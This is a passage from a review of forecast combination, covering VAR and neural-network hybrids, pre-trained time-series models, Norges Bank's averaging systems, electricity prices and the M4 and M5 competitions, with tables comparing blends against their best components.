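Zong and colleagues concluded that the gain from adding the VAR verified their hypothesis about balancing bias and variance. The gain is consistent with that hypothesis but doesn't test it. Combining two high-variance networks can produce the same gain, and so can combining two rigid models with opposite biases. Telling these cases apart requires refitting both models on resampled histories, and none of the three papers reports doing so.

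The zero forecast in the factor-model blend has no variance, so including it lowers the blend's variance. It also pulls every forecast down, which adds bias unless the other methods' forecasts were too high. This blend balanced bias and variance using a fixed rule and three simple statistical methods, without any learned model.

In the 2023 hybrid, the neural network was the biased component. Huang and Hampton explain that a network trained to minimise average error across many series tends to smooth over local bursts and so forecasts them too low. The Gaussian process reduces this bias but adds estimation error, which is a good reason to switch it off in quiet weeks. In the main text, they add its variance to the network's, but in the appendix they argue that it multiplies the variance of the network's forecast by a factor below one. Their proof treats the Gaussian process as shrinking the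 forecast, whereas the algorithm adds a correction to it and leaves the variance unchanged when the correction is off.

Zong and colleagues credit the network with catching sudden changes, while Huang and Hampton built a statistical correction because their network missed them. CS-Net's high MSE on the event counts fits the second account better. A forecaster can check each model for this bias by calculating its mean error in the weeks that follow an unusually high count. Using the weeks of the bursts themselves would be misleading, because even the best possible forecast is too low on average in weeks selected for their high counts.

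## How much such blends have gained in economics, electricity and forecasting competitions

On the political event counts, combining a VAR with a neural network lowered the MSE by 10% compared with the better of the two models alone. Few blends in other studies gain as much over their best component. Many studies compare their blend only with a simple benchmark or with its average component, both of which are easier to beat than the best component.

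### Output growth in seven countries

The best-known evidence for averaging in economics comes from combining many weak forecasts rather than two good ones. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, but combinations of them often did better than the autoregression.

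An average of forecasts can beat a benchmark even when each forecast in it is worse than the benchmark. Suppose the autoregression has an MSE of 100, and the other forecasts are unbiased, each with an MSE of 110 and an error correlation of 0.8 between every pair. By the same formula as for bagging, averaging two of them gives an MSE of 99, barely better than the autoregression, while averaging 73 gives 88. If the correlation is above 0.91, the average can't beat the autoregression, however many forecasts it includes. A forecaster who combines one VAR with one learned model has only two components, so both have to be good.

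The most successful combinations, such as the plain mean, were the least sensitive to how well each component had recently done. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with theory that assumes a stable economy. Wang and colleagues cite a similar 2013 result by Genre and others, who forecast GDP growth and unemployment and found few weighting schemes that beat the simple average.

*Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) reports a case where changing weights did help. It combined six models of US GDP growth and consumer price inflation, forecasting one quarter ahead from 1970 to 2009. The models were three autoregressions and three VARs, and each group had one model with fixed coefficients, one that switches between regimes and one whose coefficients drift. Weights that varied over time and allowed for the diversity of the forecasts gave the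 lowest root mean squared error for both series, below equal weights and all six models. The models adapt at very different speeds, so shifting weight between them can help. None of them is a machine-learning model, and the winning scheme was the study's own proposal.

An equal average of one-step forecasts from an autoregression and a VAR is itself a VAR forecast. The autoregression is a VAR with the coefficients on the other series set to zero, so averaging halves the original VAR's coefficients on those series, much as a mild Minnesota prior would shrink them.

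### A Bayesian VAR with a pre-trained model

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), the team behind MACROCAST, ran one of the largest tests of a Bayesian VAR with a learned model. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, revised in August 2026, forecasts 120 monthly US series up to 12 months ahead. The first forecasts used 25 years of data, or about 300 months. With six lags of every series, the VAR has 721 coefficients per equation, far more than the number of months, so it depends heavily on shrinkage.

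The combination is a residual hybrid, not a weighted average, because a pre-trained model forecasts the Bayesian VAR's residuals. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to a one-lag autoregression for 1985 to 2019. Moirai is Salesforce's pre-trained model, and the version of TimesFM used here is older than TimesFM-3.

| Model | 1 month, median | 1 month, worst series | 3 months, median | 12 months, median |
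|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 1.158 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| Moirai | 0.999 | 1.436 | 0.978 | 1.001 |
| VAR + Moirai correction | 0.973 | 1.139 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 1.482 | 0.980 | 1.001 |
| VAR + TimesFM correction | 0.980 | 1.150 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 1.103 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 1.101 | 0.937 | 0.979 |

One month ahead, the hybrid with Moirai has a median error 1% below the VAR's and 2% below the average of its two components. At 12 months the gain is almost zero. The benefit is larger for the worst series, where the VAR limits the effect of large errors by the pre-trained models. On its best series, however, Moirai alone had a relative error of 0.703 one month ahead, against 0.734 for the hybrid.

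A plain factor model beat both hybrids one month ahead, and Chronos-2, used alone, beat them at every horizon. The hybrids used Moirai and TimesFM, so we don't know whether adding a VAR would improve Chronos-2's forecasts. A simple average might also have done as well as the residual correction. For a series with the median errors in the table, an equal average of the VAR and either pre-trained model would match the hybrid if the two forecasts' errors had a correlation of about 0.93.

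Carriero and colleagues attribute the gain to errors that are "nearly orthogonal" at short horizons. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.07 between the VAR's and TimesFM's relative errors across the 120 series (0.33 for Moirai). This correlation measures whether two models do well on the same series, but the gain from averaging depends on whether they miss in the same direction in the same month. The low figure is a better argument for choosing a different model for each series than for averaging them.

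The other difficulty is hindsight, because Moirai's training data included many of the series it was forecasting. To see how much this might matter, Carriero and colleagues gave the econometric models a similar advantage by estimating them on all the data up to December 2022. The VAR and the factor model then beat the autoregression on most series and did much better than the pre-trained models. This advantage isn't identical to Moirai's, but its effect was far larger than the hybrid's 1% gain.

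### Smaller tests on inflation, growth and unemployment

Other studies mix the two kinds of model more directly. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites a blend of a recurrent neural network and a factor model with time-varying coefficients. The blend weighted each model in inverse proportion to its mean squared error and forecast US GDP more accurately than either model alone. Babii and colleagues describe work by Borup, Rapach and Schütte (2023) on weekly US unemployment insurance claims, in which combinations of linear and nonlinear methods did best.

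*Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026), by contrast, reports a null result. It forecast inflation and GDP growth from text with penalised regressions, trees, neural networks and ensembles. The four families performed about equally well for inflation, where most models clearly beat a random walk at one, two, six and eight quarters, but none did so significantly at four. For GDP growth, every model's error was between 0.64 and 0.77 times the random walk's. When all the models use the same predictors and reach similar accuracy, their errors may be too alike for averaging to help.

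In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, the benchmark for monthly US inflation was a no-change forecast, which repeats last month's figure, with a Gaussian spread. It did surprisingly well against Bayesian VARs and a random forest. Switching between three priors changed the VAR's scores by little more than 2%. A blend that improves on a VAR by 2% or 3% may therefore still do worse than the no-change forecast.

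### Calm periods, 2008 and 2020 to 2022

Averages over decades can hide the periods when adding a second model improved the forecast. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, separate a calm period from a turbulent one. They forecast UK inflation 1 to 24 months ahead with three components: a seasonal ARIMA model, a set of boosted trees trained on macroeconomic series, and a second set trained on the individual prices that statisticians collect for the consumer price index. Products enter and leave that sample, so the second set of trees can't follow each price and instead uses monthly summaries for 11 categories of spending, such as the share of prices that did not change and the deciles of the price changes.

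A fixed-share rule, the online method described earlier, sets the weights separately as errors become known. The results divide sharply at 2020:

| | Before 2020 | After 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trees on individual prices, against ARIMA | Worse at every horizon | Better at nearly every horizon |
| Blend of all three, against ARIMA | About level | Better at all 24 horizons |
| Adding individual prices to a blend of the other two | No gain | Significant gain |

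In the calm years the blend relied mainly on ARIMA, and including two weaker models reduced its accuracy only slightly. Equal weights would have given those two models two thirds of the forecast. The weight on the individual-price model peaked in 2023, after UK inflation had peaked in late 2022, because weights based on past errors usually adjust with a delay.

The blend beat ARIMA after 2020, but so did the individual-price model, so this result doesn't establish a gain over the best component. The successes at the 24 horizons also aren't independent, because 2020 to 2024 contains only two non-overlapping 24-month periods and one surge in prices dominates both.

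To decide which components to include, Chen and colleagues developed a test for temporary advantages. Suppose a model's loss is 1 higher than ARIMA's for 200 months and 3 lower for the next 40. ARIMA is ahead by 0.33 a month over the whole record, so a test of average accuracy would reject the model even though it was very useful for those 40 months. Their test searches all sufficiently long intervals and all horizons for the largest advantage. Such a search will always find some lucky streak, so they simulate how large the best streak would be by chance and require the observed advantage to be larger.

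Results for Brazil were similarly divided. In *Forecasting inflation using disaggregates and machine learning* (2023), models struggled to beat the Focus survey of forecasters from January 2014 to February 2020. Only a Phillips curve model, which relates inflation to economic slack, was slightly better at three months, and the difference was not significant. From March 2020, most models were significantly better than the survey. The study suggests that the models struggled in the earlier period because they had little data at first and because inflation stayed close to its target from 2017, which left little room to improve on the survey.

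TimesFM's 12-month forecasts of US housing series had a median error 0.555 times the autoregression's. Carriero and colleagues link this to the model predicting the collapse of 2007 to 2009. But its training data may include figures recorded after the collapse, so the result is poor evidence that it would have predicted the collapse at the time. The same problem affects the pre-trained models' relatively good results for 2020 to 2022, because their training data include the pandemic.

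These results support keeping a second model for turbulent periods, but not one chosen just because it did well in the last crisis. The individual-price model could be expected to help because large shocks change how many firms raise prices and by how much, and aggregate series may not fully record those changes.

### Norges Bank's averaged forecasts

Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, has used averaged forecasts since 2008. *Short-term forecasting of GDP and inflation in real time* (Aastveit, Gerdrup and Jore, 2011) describes its System for Averaging short-term Models (SAM), which combines VARs, factor models and leading-indicator models to forecast full probability distributions for inflation and mainland Norway's GDP. The bank combined models to hedge against instabilities it could not identify in advance, and it updated the system several times a quarter as new figures arrived.

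Jore (2012), in *Evaluating real-time forecasts from Norges Bank's system for averaging models*, compared the system (SAM) with the bank's published forecasts. She concluded that SAM had performed quite well and that a newer version appeared to improve the inflation forecasts. The published forecasts are a demanding comparison because staff can add judgement and news that are not in any model.

The successor, SMART, has a richer set of models. *A SMARTer way to forecast* (Bowe, Friis and colleagues, 2023) also describes its database, which stores the data as they stood at each date and past forecasts from the models, Norges Bank and other institutions. Bowe and colleagues judged that SMART "seems to provide good forecasts". According to Norges Bank's *A Smarter way to forecast*, by 2025 the bank had fully integrated SMART into its routines for inflation and GDP and was still working on machine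 learning and model combination.

The Norwegian experience is therefore stronger evidence of the blend's robustness than of a percentage gain in accuracy. A bank that must publish a forecast every quarter values a method that never fails badly, even if some single model would have been slightly more accurate over the period.

### Electricity prices

In many electricity markets, an auction sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day at once. A forecaster can treat them as one long hourly series or as 24 daily series that influence each other, as in a VAR. With seven daily lags, an unrestricted VAR would need 169 coefficients for each hour, so forecasters usually add a lasso penalty.

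Ziel and Weron compared the two approaches on 12 datasets in *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018). The VAR-type models had a small advantage overall, but not in every market, season or hour. A simple average of one model of each type could improve on both. Neither model was a neural network. They used much the same past prices, so the gain came from arranging the data differently. A forecaster can try this without collecting new series.

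Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues set up the usual open benchmark for learned models in 2021, using data from five electricity markets. They compared a lasso-penalised linear autoregression with a deep neural network. They averaged four versions of the linear model, fitted to histories of between eight weeks and four years, because short histories let the coefficients adapt quickly and long ones reduce their variance. They separately averaged four networks. A blend of the linear model and the network should be compared with these two averages.

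Singapore's electricity market provides a recent example of how similar forecasts limit the gain from an ensemble. Cai, Li and Wang (2025), in *Electricity Market Predictability*, forecast daily price changes from 619 inputs, using data from 2003 to 2023. Two boosted-tree models and a generalised linear model were the most accurate of the 15 models tested. Their MSEs for the price level were 37% to 38% below that of a no-change forecast, and 28% to 29% below that of an autoregressive benchmark.

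When the components are this close in accuracy, the remaining gain from averaging depends on how much they disagree. The best model explained about 44% of the variance of the price changes. If that total variance is scaled to 100, two such forecasts that neither overreact nor underreact each have a variance of 44 and an MSE of 56. If their correlation is 0.95, their mean squared difference is $2 \times 44 \times 0.05 = 4.4$. By the earlier identity, an equal average lowers the MSE by a quarter of this difference, or 2% of the MSE. At a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is 8%.

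Cai and colleagues tried equal weights, weights based on past errors, and optimised weights with and without a penalty on correlated predictions. When the components' predictions were highly correlated, the penalty improved the optimised ensemble enough to beat the best single model. The penalty may have helped because five of the 15 models are neural networks that differ only in their number of layers, so an equal average gives one family a third of the weight. The penalty moves weight from near-copies to models that add something different. With only one VAR and one learned model, there are no near-copies to remove, and a high correlation means that the blend has little to gain.

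### From M4's combinations to M5's boosted trees

The forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis began in the 1980s test methods on far more series than any economic study. Wang and colleagues recount that in the first, which had 1,001 series, the simple average beat the individual models. In M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined mostly statistical methods, according to its organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos. The median of four simple models came sixth. Six entries used machine learning alone, and none beat the organisers' average of three exponential-smoothing methods. The top two entries, ES-RNN and FFORMA, combined statistical methods with machine learning.

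That result is now mainly of historical interest. Boosted trees dominated the M5 competition in 2020, which used about five years of daily Walmart sales. The winner averaged six sets of boosted-tree forecasts with equal weights. The sets differed in how they grouped stores and products and in how they forecast several days ahead. The winner's error was more than 20% below that of the best statistical benchmark. Averaging still helped, but all the models averaged were boosted trees.

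The difference in data explains much of the reversal. M4's series came from unrelated sources, while M5's 30,490 product-by-store series shared promotions, prices and a calendar. A model trained on all the M5 series could learn a holiday's effect from thousands of examples. Neither competition matches the situation of a forecaster with one 96-week history, but M4 is closer.

### A statistical average against pre-trained models

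Pre-trained models seemed likely to give short, isolated series the benefit of large training sets. *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier reports exaggerated this benefit. Some used badly specified statistical models or test series that the pre-trained models had seen in training, and some gave a dataset of a few series the same weight as one with thousands.

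To prevent such leaks, they trained four kinds of network on 1.58 billion retail series and some artificial ones, then tested them on 15 datasets from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism competition. They compared the networks with ARIMA alone and with an average of four statistical models (ARIMA, exponential smoothing, theta and complex exponential smoothing). The table shows a probabilistic error score (lower is better) for eight of the datasets. Its last column gives the score of the best of the four networks on each dataset, which biases the comparison in the networks' favor.

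| Dataset | Series | Observations per series | ARIMA | Four-model average | Best of four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism, yearly | 518 | 11–47 | 0.128 | 0.145 | 0.116 |
| M3, yearly | 645 | 20–47 | 0.156 | 0.144 | 0.127 |
| M4, yearly | 23,000 | 19–841 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Tourism, quarterly | 427 | 30–130 | 0.099 | 0.075 | 0.116 |
| M3, monthly | 1,428 | 66–144 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
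| Tourism, monthly | 366 | 91–333 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| M4, monthly | 48,000 | 60–2,812 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| M4, weekly | 359 | 93–2,610 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Averaging improved on ARIMA by 24% on quarterly tourism and 8% on the yearly M3 and M4 series. It made no difference on M4's monthly series and was worse than ARIMA on two datasets, including yearly tourism, where it raised the error score by 13%. Compared with the networks, the average did best on quarterly and monthly tourism, which are strongly seasonal, and was less accurate on two of the three yearly datasets.

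Olivares and colleagues report that the statistical models beat the best pre-trained network overall by 8.2% on this score and 20% on MASE, excluding TimesFM because its training data included M4. The MASE result is doubtful. They write that a statistical method won on every dataset, but in their table PatchTST, one of the four networks, has a lower MASE than the four-model average on ten of the 15. They also give the average's score on one M3 dataset as 0.515 in the text but 0.693 in the table.

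The conclusion also became outdated quickly. By August 2026, TimesFM-3 was ahead of a similar classical average on M4 histories cut to 24 months and level with it on full histories. The classical average is still a useful benchmark. Averaging three or four statistical models takes little time to set up, and a blend with a learned model should have to beat that average.

### The gains side by side

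Across these results, history length explains little about whether blending helps. A blend gained 10% with 48 observations and lost badly with 200. The number of series doesn't separate the successes from the failures either. Similar accuracy between the methods helps, as it should in theory, but it isn't sufficient. The Bayesian VAR and Moirai were almost equally accurate on the typical series, and combining them gained 1%. Similar accuracy isn't always necessary either. On simulated growth that levels off, an average beat its best member even though its weakest member had twice the best one's error, so the methods must often have missed in opposite directions.

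In the table, negative numbers are improvements. They look larger in MSE than in the other measures, since a 10% lower MSE is only about a 5% lower root mean squared error. For equal weights, the last column can't be positive, so a negative number there doesn't show that the blend was worth making. Hardly any study reports how its components' errors correlate over time, and the three correlations in the table are calculated from published error figures, assuming equal weights. Researchers are also more likely to publish a blend that worked, so the typical unpublished one has probably gained less.

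| Blend and measure | History | Series | Weakest component's error against the best's | Error correlation | Blend against best component | Blend against average component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classical methods, simulated growth that levels off (MASE) | 48 observations | 200 | +109% | Not reported | −10% | −41% |
| CS-Net 1 + VAR, event counts (MSE) | 170 weeks | 5,200 | +8% | About 0.72 | −10% | −14% |
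| CS-Net 1 + VAR, Wikipedia visits (MSE) | 300 days | 1,400 | +24% | About 0.68 | −6% | −16% |
| Flusion's main trees + autoregression (WIS) | One typical flu season, plus older measures for the trees | About 50 | +30% | Not reported | −1% | −14% |
| Carriero and colleagues, VAR + Moirai correction, 1 month (median relative RMSE) | 25 years or more, monthly | 120 | +2% | Not reported over time | −1% | −2% |
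| Chen and colleagues, ARIMA + two sets of trees, before 2020 (absolute error) | Monthly data from 1996 | 1 | Not reported | Not reported | About level with ARIMA | Not reported |
| XGBoost + LightGBM, M5 (scaled RMSE) | About 5 years, daily | 28,298 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.3% | Not reported |
| Two recurrent networks, Bitcoin (MSE) | Daily prices | 1 | +79% | About 0.62 | +11% | −20% |
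| Three classical methods, simulated seasonal ARIMA process (MASE) | 200 observations | 200 | +367% | Not reported | +91% | −17% |
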